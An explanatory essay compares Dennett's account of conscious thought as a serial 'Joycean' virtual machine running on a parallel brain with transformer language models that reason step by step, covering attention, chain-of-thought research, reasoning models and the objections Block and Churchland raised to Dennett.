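# Dennett's Joycean machine and the step-by-step reasoning of language models

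## How a language model writes, and what a virtual machine is

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) was an American philosopher who held that the stream of conscious thought is a kind of software, which he called a Joycean machine. In his account, this software takes one step at a time, works largely in words, and runs on a brain whose many parts work at once. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write out long reasoning before they answer. They write it one word or piece of a word at a time, and they too run on hardware that performs many operations at once. Does such a model resemble the mind as Dennett described it?

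### Serial, parallel and virtual

A computation is serial if its steps happen one after another, and parallel if many of them happen at the same time. Antikythera's *Generality*, a chapter of an online book about intelligence, gives the example of a field of flowers. A bee flying over the field attends to one flower at a time. The human visual system takes in the whole field at a glance, and the red flowers pop out in a fraction of a second, because many patches of visual cortex check for red at the same time. They can do this because no patch needs another's result. Now suppose that each flower carried a tag with the position of the next flower to look at. A glance would pick up all the tags together, but finding the end of the trail would still mean following it from tag to tag.

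A virtual machine is a machine that exists because of how another machine underneath it behaves. It has its own states and its own rules for moving between them, and one can describe both without mentioning the hardware. A word processor, for example, has pages, a cursor and an undo button, but none of these is a physical part of the laptop.

A virtual machine can be parallel even when the hardware is serial. An old computer with a single processor carried out one instruction at a time, yet its owner could listen to music while typing a letter. The processor ran the music player for a few thousandths of a second, recorded where it had stopped, did the same with the word processor, and went back to the music. The switching was too fast to notice, so for practical purposes the owner had two machines.

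Parallel hardware can also run a serial virtual machine. The processor in a present-day laptop starts several instructions together and runs a later one early if the numbers it needs are ready. But it releases the results in the order in which the program lists the instructions. A programmer can therefore treat the chip as if it carried out one instruction at a time and, timing aside, will hardly ever catch it doing otherwise. Dennett proposes that the brain, too, is parallel hardware running a serial virtual machine. In *Précis of Consciousness Explained*, a summary of his best-known book, Dennett (1993) wrote that the seriality of this virtual machine is not a "hard-wired" design feature.

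### From one token to the next

Most large language models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this type of neural network for machine translation. The original network had one stack of layers to read the source sentence and another to write the translation. Most language models of the kind discussed here keep only the writing stack.

Suppose a model has to continue the text "The cafeteria had 23 apples. They used 20 to make lunch, so they had". The text is first split into a sequence of tokens, which are common words or parts of words. Antikythera's *Transformers*, from the same online book, explains that a model that worked letter by letter would waste capacity on spelling, while one that worked only in whole words could not handle unusual names or computer code. Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the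 basic 2017 model). The 2017 model also adds a second vector that marks the token's position in the text.

The vectors now pass through a fixed stack of layers, six in the case of the 2017 model's writing stack. The first job of a layer is attention, which moves information between positions. Every position produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The network compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions it may look at, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the corresponding values:

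$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all the positions, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and softmax turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. At the final "had" in the example, attention could fetch the 23 and the 20 from earlier positions. The 2017 model runs eight such lookups in parallel in each layer. After attention, a small network transforms the vector at each position separately, and the result goes to the next layer.

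At the top of the stack, the model turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the example, a good model would give most of the probability to "3". A run from input to output is called a forward pass, and the vectors the network computes along the way are its activations. The model's weights are the numbers learned in training, and unlike activations, they stay the same from one pass to the next.

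The program then samples: it picks one token at random, in accordance with the probabilities. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens them. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of that token is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If there are only two candidate tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being chosen at $T=1$ and 88% at $T=0.5$. The program appends the chosen token to the text, discards the other candidate, and repeats the process with the longer text.

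### What runs in parallel and what has to wait

Within a layer, nearly all the arithmetic runs in parallel. The layer compares queries with keys in one large matrix multiplication, and graphics chips compute thousands of pieces of it at once.

During training, the parallelism extends over the whole text. This was the main practical advantage over recurrent networks, the earlier standard, which read a text by keeping a running summary of it. As the tutorial *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, a recurrent network needs the summary at one token before it can compute the summary at the next, so training time grows in proportion to the length of the text. A transformer keeps no such summary, and in training it predicts the next token at every position of a complete text simultaneously. A mask keeps later tokens from influencing each prediction by setting their attention scores to minus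 infinity, which makes their weights zero. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) gives the masked equations for processing all the tokens at once and notes that they are equivalent to processing the tokens in order. Vaswani and colleagues measured the gain by counting the operations that must run one after another. For a text of $n$ tokens, this count grows with $n$ in a recurrent layer but stays constant in an attention layer. However, attention compares all pairs of positions, so the total amount of work grows with $n^2$.

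Two parts of the computation must still happen in sequence. Each layer after the first takes the previous layer's output as its input, so the layers run one after another. When the model writes, it also has to produce tokens one at a time, because the program must pick each token before the model can use it to compute the next. This second constraint doesn't apply during training or when the model reads a user's question, because the text already exists and the model can process all of it in parallel.

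The mask prevents a later token from changing the keys and values of an earlier one. The program can therefore store them in a key-value cache and look them up, instead of recomputing all the earlier positions for every new token. Each step then has direct access to the states of the steps before it, as *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) says of attention in general.

The cache deserves some care, because it is tempting to think that the visible text is all that one forward pass leaves to the next. Antikythera describes transformers in that way, as networks that maintain no hidden state between tokens, and infers that a model which solved a whole word problem within a single pass would have no means of recalling the steps. That goes too far. It is true that the cache contains nothing that the program couldn't recompute from the text. But its vectors can hold intermediate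 results that the model never wrote down, and later passes can consult them. (Whether a model does consult them when someone asks it to explain itself is another matter, and an experimental one.)

The cache does not allow a loop. When the model processes a new token, each layer can use what lower layers computed at earlier tokens, but not what that layer itself or higher layers computed at those tokens. To use a result from the top layer for further work at the bottom, the model has to write it out as a token.

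### Chain of thought, from scratchpads to reasoning models

Researchers began to use this route deliberately around 2021. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) observed that a transformer is usually asked for the result of a calculation in one forward pass, with a fixed number of layers, however hard the calculation is. They let the model write intermediate steps first, in what they called a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the training text went through the school method: add 9 and 7, write 6 and carry 1; add 2, 5 and the carried 1, write 8 and carry 0; the answer is 86.

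They trained models on sums of up to eight digits and tested them on sums of nine and ten. Without a scratchpad, models of every size, up to a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), failed completely. With a scratchpad, larger models did better. On a second task, working out the value of a polynomial, the scratchpad raised the score of a 137-billion-parameter model that saw only four worked examples from 8.8% to 20.1%. But when the model had to predict the output of Python programs that people had written, with only 374 training problems to learn from, it got 5% right with the scratchpad and 10% without.

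Nye and colleagues offered several reasons why writing should help. The model can spend more computation on a harder problem, and it can keep intermediate results in the text, where attention will find them, so that it no longer has to hold everything in activations. They also hoped to stop small errors from building up. A vector can drift a little at every step of a long calculation, whereas a written 6 is exactly a 6. (A wrong digit is just as durable, of course.)

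Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect without any training and gave it its name. They define a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps in natural language that lead to the final output. They illustrate it with a longer version of the cafeteria problem, in which the cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the example in the prompt gave only an answer, the model answered 27. When the example first worked through its sum in words, the model did the same, found that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. With eight such examples, the largest models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Models much below 100 billion parameters gained nothing, and the smaller ones produced chains that were fluent but illogical.

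Two of their control experiments narrow down why the reasoning helped. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer instead of reasoning, and in the other, it wrote the reasoning after the answer. Both did about as well as no reasoning at all. To improve the answer, the steps had to have content and come before it. Extra tokens alone were not enough for these models, which had not been trained to use dots, and neither was a prompt that might only have reminded them of what they knew.

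The method soon became ordinary practice. Antikythera cites an independent evaluation from 2023 in which ChatGPT got 84% of a set of word problems wrong, but only 20% wrong when the testers asked it to show its work. The technique is limited, however, because the model writes a single text and only adds to the end of it. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that neither a scratchpad nor a chain of thought keeps alternative candidate states.

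In all this work, the model imitated steps that people had shown it, or the prompt drew out a habit it already had. With reasoning models, training acts on the chain of thought itself. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, the attempts are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024) introduced o1, the first prominent example. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, against 12% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training. Its accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on its chain of thought before answering. OpenAI hid the raw chain from users and showed them a summary written by the model. It has since deprecated o1.

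OpenAI's post left out most of the recipe. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published one. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described a first model, R1-Zero, whose reward had two equally weighted parts: one for a correct final answer, which a program could check, and one for putting the reasoning between two markers ahead of the answer. Nothing in the reward concerned what the reasoning said. For each question the model wrote 16 responses, and the training compared each response's reward $r_i$ with those of the whole group:

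$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

A positive $A_i$ makes the tokens of that response more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If all 16 responses have the right format and 4 have the correct answer, those 4 each get about +1.7 and the other 12 each get about −0.6. Every token in a response gets the same value, so useful and useless steps in a correct response are reinforced equally.

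R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training, and its responses grew steadily longer, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, although it was not rewarded for length. For R1, the model the paper is named after, DeepSeek added training on examples chosen for readability and a reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language. The language reward made the model slightly worse at its tasks, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the result easier to read.

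## Dennett's serial machine on a parallel brain

Dennett described the Joycean machine in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), mainly in chapters 7 to 9. In much of the rest of the book, he argued against a picture of the mind that he thought most scientists held without noticing.

### The Cartesian Theater

Descartes thought that the immaterial mind met the body at the pineal gland, near the middle of the brain. Hardly any neuroscientists now believe in an immaterial mind, but Dennett thinks many still assume that what the eyes and ears pick up has to reach some central place in the brain, and that a person becomes conscious of it when it arrives there. Dennett calls this place the Cartesian Theater and denies that it exists. In his Précis, he calls the belief in it Cartesian materialism, because it gives up Descartes's immaterial mind but keeps the meeting point.

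One problem with a theater is that it needs an inner viewer to make sense of the show. That viewer would need a mind too, and we would then have to explain that mind.

Another problem is timing. Richard Rorty, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books in 1991, picked out what he thought was Dennett's neatest example. A psychologist flashes a red spot and, very soon afterwards, a green spot a little way off. People report a single spot that moves across and turns from red to green about halfway. Yet the brain can't have produced the green half of the movement before the green spot appeared. It may have delayed the experience until it had registered the green spot, then filled in the middle. Dennett calls this version Stalinesque, after the show trials whose scripts officials wrote in advance. Or the person may have seen a red spot and then a green one, with nothing in between, and the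 brain immediately replaced the memory. Dennett calls this version Orwellian, after the rewriting of old newspapers in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

If the Theater existed, one of these accounts would have to be right, because the invented movement either appeared on the stage or did not. Dennett holds that no possible evidence could decide between them. The accounts differ only in where they draw the line between what happens before consciousness and what happens after it, and over such short times he considers any line arbitrary. He compares the question to asking exactly when the British Empire learned that the War of 1812 was over. Diplomats signed the peace on 24 December 1814, but British troops who had not heard of it fought the Battle of New Orleans in January. A historian could find out when each official got the news, but there is no further fact about when the Empire did.

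### Many drafts at once

In Dennett's alternative, the Multiple Drafts model, many specialist circuits work at the same time, and each settles a small matter, such as whether a patch is red or a sound is a voice. No central viewer has to check the results. Other circuits combine, revise or ignore them, so at any moment the brain holds several incomplete versions of what is going on. Most disappear quickly, but a few last long enough to affect what the person says, does and remembers.

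Whether a perception lasts in memory can depend on when someone asks about it. A driver who has been deep in conversation for several miles may remember nothing of the road. If her passenger had suddenly asked about the car in front, though, she could probably have said something about it, and she might then have remembered it later. So her forgetting doesn't show that she drove unconsciously.

Dennett's model borrows from Pandemonium, a program that Oliver Selfridge described in the 1950s, in which many small units called demons competed in parallel. In *Consciousness Explained: Ignoring Ryle and Co.* (1995), the philosopher Sonia Sedivy reconstructs Dennett's version. Circuits with simple contents join into coalitions with more complex contents, the coalitions compete without a referee, and the sequence of winners makes up the stream of experience. A later winner can revise what an earlier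 one established.

The account so far explains how a brain could manage without a Theater, but not why people's thoughts seem to come one after another. On pages 253–54 of the book, Dennett attributes this apparent sequence to a virtual machine that promotes some of the drafts to further roles "in swift succession". He then needs to explain how a brain could have acquired such a machine.

### A question with nobody there

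According to Dennett, the brain's specialised circuits evolved for tasks such as ducking, recognising faces, throwing and picking berries, and people later found new uses for them. One circuit's results are not automatically available to the others. *Are we explaining consciousness yet?* (Dennett, 2001) cites the psychologist Paul Rozin, who argued in 1976 that specialised abilities start out so closely tied to the systems they serve that the rest of the brain cannot use them.

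Dennett's story begins with early humans who already had a simple language and used it to ask one another for help. Suppose a woman asks aloud where the good flints are, and nobody is near enough to hear. She hears the question herself, which sets off the same process that would have answered a companion, and she finds herself saying "by the river". Part of her brain already had the information, but the part that needed it had no internal route to it. Speaking and hearing the question connected the two. Dennett calls such a connection a virtual wire. Other kinds of speech could work the same way. In a retelling quoted by Mind Matters' *Did the Human Mind Originate in Telling Ourselves Stories?* (2020), our ancestors also admonished themselves, and then worked harder.

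Speaking aloud is slow, and it lets rivals overhear where the flints are. Dennett supposes that people took to muttering and eventually dropped the sound, so that the loop continued inside the head.

Sedivy explains that, for Dennett, the main function of a brain is to "produce future", or anticipate what is coming so that the animal can act in time. An animal can only do this if the relevant fact comes to mind at the right moment, so it also has the second-order problem of what to think about next. A person can often solve this problem by asking herself a question, which would have made the habit worth keeping. On this account, other animals can stimulate themselves to some degree, but language greatly extended the ability.

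No record exists of the first person to answer her own question, and Dennett presented the episode as a reconstruction of how things might have gone. He had defended this kind of speculation earlier, in *Julian Jaynes's Software Archeology*, which discusses the psychologist's claim that human consciousness began only in the second millennium BC. Dennett argued there that many of the episodes in such a story can be replaced with others that serve the same purpose. By this standard, the accidental question is replaceable too. Perhaps inner speech began with children who copied their parents' instructions, or with people rehearsing what they planned to say. But the hypothesis does require that the words a person produces bring up information she would not otherwise have used.

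### Memes as installers

Dennett used memes to explain how a useful habit could spread beyond its inventor. Richard Dawkins had introduced the word for units of culture that copy themselves from brain to brain, as genes do from body to body. The philosopher Ned Block, in *What Is Dennett's Theory a Theory of?*, gives the wheel, the calendar and the alphabet as examples. On page 210 of *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett writes that human consciousness is a huge complex of memes, or more exactly of their effects in brains, and is best understood as a "von Neumannesque" virtual machine running on the parallel architecture of a brain that evolved for other things.

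Dennett had already compared consciousness to software when he discussed Jaynes. Jaynes had tied his theory to the anatomy of the brain, and Dennett was happy to drop that part. He thought the hardware may be the same now as it was thousands of years ago, and that the change came from people acquiring certain concepts. He compared consciousness to baseball and money, which could not exist before anyone had the concept of them.

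Children acquire the machine along with their language. In a passage that Sedivy quotes, Dennett says that people install "an already invented and largely 'debugged'" system of habits in a partly unstructured brain. On page 221 he gives talking to oneself as a prime example of these habits. A child who learns to answer when a parent asks "What do we do first?" can later ask herself the same question, until the habit is so familiar that she no longer notices it. Each person also discovers some habits alone.

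In the London Review of Books, Rorty quotes Dennett's hypothesis that human consciousness is too recent for evolution to have built it into the brain's innate machinery, and that it is largely a product of cultural evolution, passed on through early training. On this hypothesis, its installation depends on a vast number of tiny adjustments in the brain, so an anatomist probably could not see its important features. Rorty likens the process to training a neural network, where nobody writes down the steps and the system changes little by little until it does something its teachers approve of.

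The last part of the hypothesis makes it harder to test. Dennett predicts that anatomists will find no special structure for the stream of thought, but one would expect the same result if no such machine existed. The evidence has to come from what people can do and whether this varies with what they have learned.

### What comes from von Neumann, and what from Joyce

In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann described a design that most later computers followed. A large memory holds both the data and the instructions. A single processor fetches one instruction, carries it out, and goes on to the next. To work out (4 + 5) × 3, it adds 4 and 5, holds the 9, and then multiplies by 3. The memory may contain millions of other numbers, but they have no effect until the processor fetches them through a narrow channel, which engineers came to call the von Neumann bottleneck.

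Dennett sees a similar arrangement in conscious thought. A person has a huge store of knowledge and many specialised abilities, but only a little of this can occupy conscious thought at any moment. He concludes that serial computers resemble conscious thought because their inventors indirectly modelled them on it. In 1936 Alan Turing designed an imaginary computing machine by considering how a person calculates with pencil and paper, reading a symbol, applying a rule, writing the result and moving on. Von Neumann's practical design developed from that idea.

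Dennett doesn't take the comparison much further. A brain has no processor and no numbered memory addresses from which to fetch instructions. He says the seriality results from a succession of coalitions among the specialists. The wording on page 221 is equally cautious, with one "thing" happening and then another in "roughly" the same "place".

Dennett named his serial machine "Joycean" after James Joyce, who wrote out his characters' thoughts in *Ulysses* (1922) as they might occur. A man walking through Dublin thinks of the soap in his pocket, then a funeral, then his wife's singing. People's thoughts come in sequence, as a von Neumann computer's steps do, but they are often interrupted, half finished or prompted by association instead of following a program exactly.

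### Speech without an author

If words drive the stream of consciousness, something has to produce them. Dennett rejects the common view that a speaker first decides what to say, in some form that is not yet language, and then translates it into words. He objects that this requires a Central Meaner, an inner author who already knows the message and who is no easier to explain than the audience in the Cartesian Theater.

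In chapter 8, Dennett proposes instead that many word-forming processes are active at the same time. They produce candidate words and phrases, while other processes favour candidates that suit the speaker's current aims. The person says the combination that wins. An available phrase can also change what the speaker wants to say. For example, a guest may be looking for something kind to say about a bad dinner. "Interesting" comes to mind but sounds rude. Then "generous" comes to mind, "portions" goes with it, and she finds herself praising the size of the portions, about which she had no opinion a second earlier.

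The first chapter of the book describes a party game in which a story emerges without an author. One player leaves the room, believing that the others will hear someone's dream, which she must then reconstruct by asking yes-or-no questions. The others actually hear no dream. They answer yes if the last letter of her question is in the first half of the alphabet and no otherwise, unless that would contradict an earlier answer. Her guesses and their arbitrary answers still produce a dream, often an embarrassing one. Dennett used the game to explain dreams and hallucinations, and his account of speech relies on the same principle.

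In silent speech, the winning sentence goes back into the system and changes which candidates are likely to win next, just as an overheard remark would. Dennett offered this as a sketch, and it leaves a good deal open, such as how the competition produces grammatical sentences so reliably.

### What the stream is for

Running a serial machine on parallel hardware is inefficient. Most people need many seconds to multiply 37 by 24 in their heads but recognise a friend's face almost at once, even though a computer needs far more arithmetic to recognise the face. Dennett therefore has to explain what the slower, serial method is good for.

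One use of talking to oneself is self-control. An animal's behaviour tends to follow whichever process is strongest at the moment, so a smell or a noise can interrupt what it was doing. A person who says "keys first" to herself can return to an aim that a noise had pushed aside. Talking to oneself also keeps a problem in mind. For example, repeating a telephone number on the way to the phone extends a memory that would otherwise fade within seconds.

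The stream also links specialists that otherwise don't communicate, as in the story of the flints. Dennett found an early statement of this idea in a 1959 comment on Pandemonium by the computer scientist John McCarthy, who suggested that conscious thought might be what the demons shout for each other to hear, while unconscious thought goes on inside them. Dennett added that each winning content changes the chances of those that follow. A run of winners that support one another can control the competition for a while, forming a temporary coalition that does what one might have expected a permanent executive to do.

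### Five separate claims

Dennett presents all this as one theory. It contains at least five claims:

- *Parallelism:* the brain's hardware consists of many processes that work at the same time.
- *Seriality:* the stream of conscious thought that runs on this hardware takes one step after another.
- *Language:* words drive the stream.
- *Culture:* people acquire the machine by learning from others.
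- *Consciousness:* to run this machine is what human consciousness is.

Any one of them could be false while the rest were true, and a language model might satisfy one and fail another.

That the brain works in parallel is the least controversial of Dennett's claims. Even if the brain's circuits instead took turns very fast, like programs on an old single-processor computer, they could support the same learned stream of words. His claim that the stream is serial would be false if people had learned to hold two inner conversations at once. Those conversations could still be in words and come from culture, and running both could still be what consciousness is.

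Some people who learn to calculate with an abacus later do it by imagining the beads. They move the imaginary beads one step at a time, and they learned how from a teacher, but the beads are not words. If all conscious thought were like this, it would still be serial and learned, but the claim that it depends on language would be false. Dennett himself says that wordless images carry some memes, though language carries most, and in the book he describes drawing as another way of stimulating oneself. The claim about language is more plausible if it means that words do most of the guiding of conscious thought than if it means that nothing else could guide it.

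The Culture claim would be false if inner speech developed on its own, as walking does. Children would still learn words from other people, but they wouldn't have to learn the habit of using them silently. This possibility is easy to miss because language itself is cultural. Evidence that children learn to speak doesn't alone show that they learn to think serially.

Dennett could be right about how people deliberate and wrong about consciousness. The Joycean machine might explain how someone plans a journey but have nothing to do with what it is like to have toothache. Sedivy quotes Dennett as saying, on page 281, that anyone or anything controlled by such a virtual machine is conscious "in the fullest sense" because it has the machine. The philosopher Frank Jackson pointed out that a relatively simple device could run a Joycean machine without being conscious. In a reply to his critics,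 Dennett agreed that complexity matters. He said the machine must be rich enough for others to predict its behaviour in detail by attributing beliefs and desires to it, which he said amounts to passing the Turing test, a test of whether judges can tell a machine's conversation from a person's. So even on his own account, seriality and words are not enough for consciousness.

### Fame in the brain, and after

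From the mid-1990s Dennett used a different image, describing consciousness as "cerebral celebrity". In a definition that Block quotes, conscious contents are those that last and monopolise resources long enough to have typical effects on memory, the control of behaviour and so on. Dennett later explained that the Multiple Drafts model had not been vivid enough to displace the Theater from people's imaginations. He also called the idea "fame in the brain", although he thought "clout" was more accurate because nobody in the brain watches the famous contents.

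The main point of the comparison is that fame consists in its effects. Dennett tells of a first-time novelist, Jim, who is about to appear on the cover of *Time* and on Oprah Winfrey's show. Then an earthquake destroys San Francisco, nobody pays attention to anything else for a month, and Jim does not become famous. In the same way, a content that was about to influence memory, speech and action but never did was not conscious, even for a few milliseconds. Dennett asked "then what happens?" in the 1991 book, and in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness* (2018) he still regarded it as the question to ask about any content that reaches consciousness.

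Parallelism survives this change. Seriality becomes looser. One process dominates until a stronger one displaces it, but this no longer requires a learned routine that resembles a computer's. Language and culture are no longer part of the definition, because a smell can dominate the brain of a dog, which has neither. The claim about consciousness is still an identity claim, but Dennett now identifies consciousness with influence, which a brain could have without a Joycean machine. Block objected that this kind of celebrity is plainly biological and not cultural. Dennett and the philosopher Paul Churchland also disagreed about animals. In *The virtues of virtual machines* (1999), Densmore and Dennett allowed that this disagreement appeared to be fairly major, though perhaps due to a misunderstanding.

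But Dennett kept the older theory. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he again said that the brain simulates a serial machine on parallel hardware. Conscious Entities' *Dennett recants* (2017) quotes the passage with disapproval. Dennett gave culture an even larger role in the book than he had in 1991. He treated words as the best examples of memes and credited memes with turning brains into minds that can understand what they do. He described consciousness as a user-illusion, a simplified presentation like the icons on a computer screen, which let someone use the machine without knowing how it works.

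By then he also spoke of virtual machines in the plural. The blog New Savanna (2015) quotes his reply to the biologist Tecumseh Fitch, in which he lists machines for long division, speaking French, flying a plane and sight-reading Mozart. Culture has to install all four, but only some of them are serial or run on words. Long division fits the 1991 description well, but sight-reading does not, because a pianist reads ahead, moves both hands and listens at the same time, using hardly any words.

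## Philosophical objections and Dennett's replies

Dennett's critics could agree that people talk silently to themselves and think better for it, but they objected to the theory of consciousness he based on this. If culture installs the Joycean machine, and running it makes people conscious, then babies and dogs are apparently not conscious, or at least not in the way adults are. Ned Block and Paul Churchland both found that incredible. Other philosophers objected that too much happens in a mind at once for a serial program to account for it.

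### Block's dilemma

Block thinks Dennett never settled what his theory is about. "Consciousness", he says, is a mongrel notion, one word for several different things. He compares Dennett's use of it to Aristotle's use of "velocity", which sometimes meant speed at an instant and sometimes average speed, though Aristotle didn't see the difference. His argument is a dilemma:

1. Each kind of consciousness is either something people have by nature or something that obviously takes culture.
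2. If people have it by nature, it is false that culture constructs it.
3. If it obviously takes culture, it is banal to say so.
4. So there is no kind of consciousness for which Dennett's claim is both true and interesting.

Most of Block's paper defends the first premise by going through the kinds one at a time. Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, such as what it is like to feel pain or smell coffee. Block grants that culture affects it. In an example he borrows from Dennett, someone finds a lost Bach cantata whose first seven notes happen to match "Rudolph the Red-Nosed Reindeer", and we can't hear it as Bach's congregation did. But Block replies that culture affects feet too. People who have always gone barefoot in the Himalayas have different feet from people who wear narrow high heels all day, and nobody concludes that feet are a cultural construction. Helen Keller, who was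 deaf and blind, began to learn language at about seven, and Block thinks we shouldn't take seriously the question of whether she had her first experience of eating then. Children also have to see and hear before they can pick up any culture.

A content is access-conscious if it is ready for use in reasoning and in controlling action. People can usually report such contents, but Block left reporting out of the definition so that animals would qualify. Dogs, for example, have access consciousness because they use what they see to guide what they do. Access consciousness need not be present at birth to be biological, since teeth are biological and develop later. Block thinks access consciousness is the kind of consciousness that Dennett's "fame in the brain" most closely describes, so he counts such fame as biological.

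Monitoring consciousness involves thoughts about one's own mental states. A child who says "Carry me, my leg hurts" has such a thought, and Block doubts that some clever child in prehistory had to invent this kind of thinking. Self-consciousness, in its minimal form, is the ability to think about oneself at all. When experimenters painted a spot on the foreheads of anaesthetised chimpanzees, the animals later looked in a mirror, touched the spot and tried to wipe it off. Human children begin to do the same in the middle of their second year. Block admits that this evidence could conceivably have favoured Dennett, but he thinks it counts against him.

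Block accepts that one kind of consciousness requires culture. Some people think of themselves as a single, undivided self, and others, including Block and Dennett, think of themselves as a loose federation of parts. Both thoughts require a rather sophisticated concept of the self. But Block does not consider this a discovery about consciousness, since nobody could think of herself as the chair of a department before there were departments either.

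In *Get Real*, a reply to fourteen essays on his work, Dennett (1994) took the option that Block considered hopeless. He said his claim really was about how things look, sound and smell to people, and that Block was wrong to think this was obviously a basic biological feature.

Part of Dennett's defence was that experience can't be separated from access. An itch has to be an itch for somebody, so anyone who believes in phenomenal consciousness already needs some notion of access and has to say how much is enough for experience. The part of the brain that steers the eyes has access to the boundaries between colours. If that were enough, an anaesthetised monkey whose eyes still moved in response to colours would be having an experience.

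Dennett also denied that biology guarantees fame in the brain. He thought a newborn's brain is not yet organised so that its parts influence one another as an adult's do, and his story about talking to oneself was meant to suggest how language could change that. To show what a less integrated brain might be like, he quoted Peter Gärdenfors's account of how a snake eats a mouse. The snake strikes by sight or by sensing heat, then tracks the wounded mouse by smell, even if the mouse has died in front of its eyes. It then finds the head by touch alone. A python with a mouse in its coils will search for it by smell, although it could sense where the mouse is through its own muscles. Dennett asked whether the snake itself has access to any of this information, or only its various parts do. He proposed that people gradually acquire the systems the snake lacks, largely through culture.

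Block had taken Dennett's comparison of consciousness to money to mean that nobody can be conscious without the concept of consciousness. Dennett withdrew that claim, saying he had overstated the point on purpose. He replied that consciousness requires a family of concepts, which need not include the concept of consciousness itself. Learning a concept gives a person new abilities, and Dennett suggests that it may do so by linking parts of the brain that were not connected before.

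Dennett's reply gets him out of the banal half of the dilemma, because it is bold to claim that the parts of a human brain share information as widely as they do because of culture. But he defends this claim mainly as a possibility, by asking whether Block finds it inconceivable, and a snake is a convenient choice of animal. A dog that smells a rabbit and then looks around for it seems to use one sense to direct another without being taught to. Dennett would need evidence that babies are more like the snake than the dog in this respect.

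Dennett also concludes that fame in the brain is "in part" a cultural creation. Block had already said that culture modulates it without creating it, so they disagree mostly about how much culture contributes. Block's objection therefore holds against the statement in *Consciousness Explained* that human consciousness is itself a huge complex of memes, but it doesn't rule out the more modest idea that learning to talk lets people make much wider use of what their brains register.

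### Churchland's recurrent networks

Churchland thinks Dennett was looking for the right kind of explanation, and agrees that a content is conscious because of what the brain does with it, whatever the content is about. But in a chapter of *Neurophilosophy at Work* first published in 2002, Churchland (2007) argues that the brain's wiring is enough to explain this.

The wiring Churchland has in mind is recurrent. In a purely feedforward network, signals travel one way, from the senses through successive layers of cells. In a recurrent network, some connections also run back from later layers to earlier ones, as many do in animal brains. Churchland holds that consciousness consists roughly of directing attention, trying out interpretations, holding the results in short-term memory, and using them to keep up a running story of what is happening. He also holds that recurrent wiring produces all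 four activities and that other animals have this wiring too. From these premises he concludes that nobody had to invent consciousness, and that animals have it as vividly as people do.

Suppose a man is waiting at a station for his sister. Signals from the higher layers of his visual system travel back to a middle layer and make it more likely to produce the pattern for her face than any other. This directs his attention as he looks at the crowd, and he is quicker to interpret a blurred figure as her. The middle layer also receives a compressed record of its own activity from a few milliseconds earlier. A pattern can therefore go round the loop many times before another replaces it, which gives the network a short-term memory. Since each state depends on the one before, the network can also represent things that unfold in time, such as a bouncing ball or a spoken sentence. The loops can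 run without input from the senses, as in a daydream. Churchland speculates that they shut down in deep sleep while the forward connections keep working, so that a baby's cry can still wake its parents.

If the wiring does all this, there is no need for a virtual von Neumann machine to explain it. Churchland also thinks the idea makes little sense, because a machine must already be something like a von Neumann computer before it can load software, and a brain is not. He objects to comparing memes to viruses for similar reasons. A virus makes millions of copies in one body, but nobody has more than one copy of Einstein's theory of gravity. Nor is a perfect copy of Newton's laws enough to pass a physics exam. Learning such theories can take years, because the brain has to adjust a vast number of connections.

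Churchland had made an earlier version of this case in a 1995 book, and Densmore and Dennett replied to it in *The virtues of virtual machines*. They accepted most of what he said about networks, but thought he had mistaken the virtual machine for a threat to his theory when it was a supplement the theory badly needed. Churchland had listed seven features of consciousness that any theory must explain. Densmore and Dennett argued that the virtual machine accounted for more of them than he had recognised, and that it also answered some questions that recurrent networks could not. Churchland (1999) responded in the same issue of the journal with *Densmore and Dennett on virtual machines and consciousness*. In his 2002 chapter, he still concluded that the virtual von Neumann machine and its associated metaphors "have to go".

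Densmore and Dennett have the stronger argument about the serial stream. Recurrent wiring enables a brain to produce sequences, but it doesn't determine which ones. Churchland himself says that depends on what the network encounters while learning, which for a child includes years of other people's questions and instructions. Similarly, the wiring of a pianist's brain may explain how she can play one note after another, but an explanation of why she is playing a particular waltz has to mention the composer and probably her teacher.

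Churchland's complaint about loading software is mainly about a metaphor, since Dennett had himself described the installation as a great many tiny adjustments in the brain. Churchland is also mistaken that a von Neumann machine could not be software because it is a way of organising hardware. An ordinary laptop can run a program that imitates an old computer, including its processor and memory.

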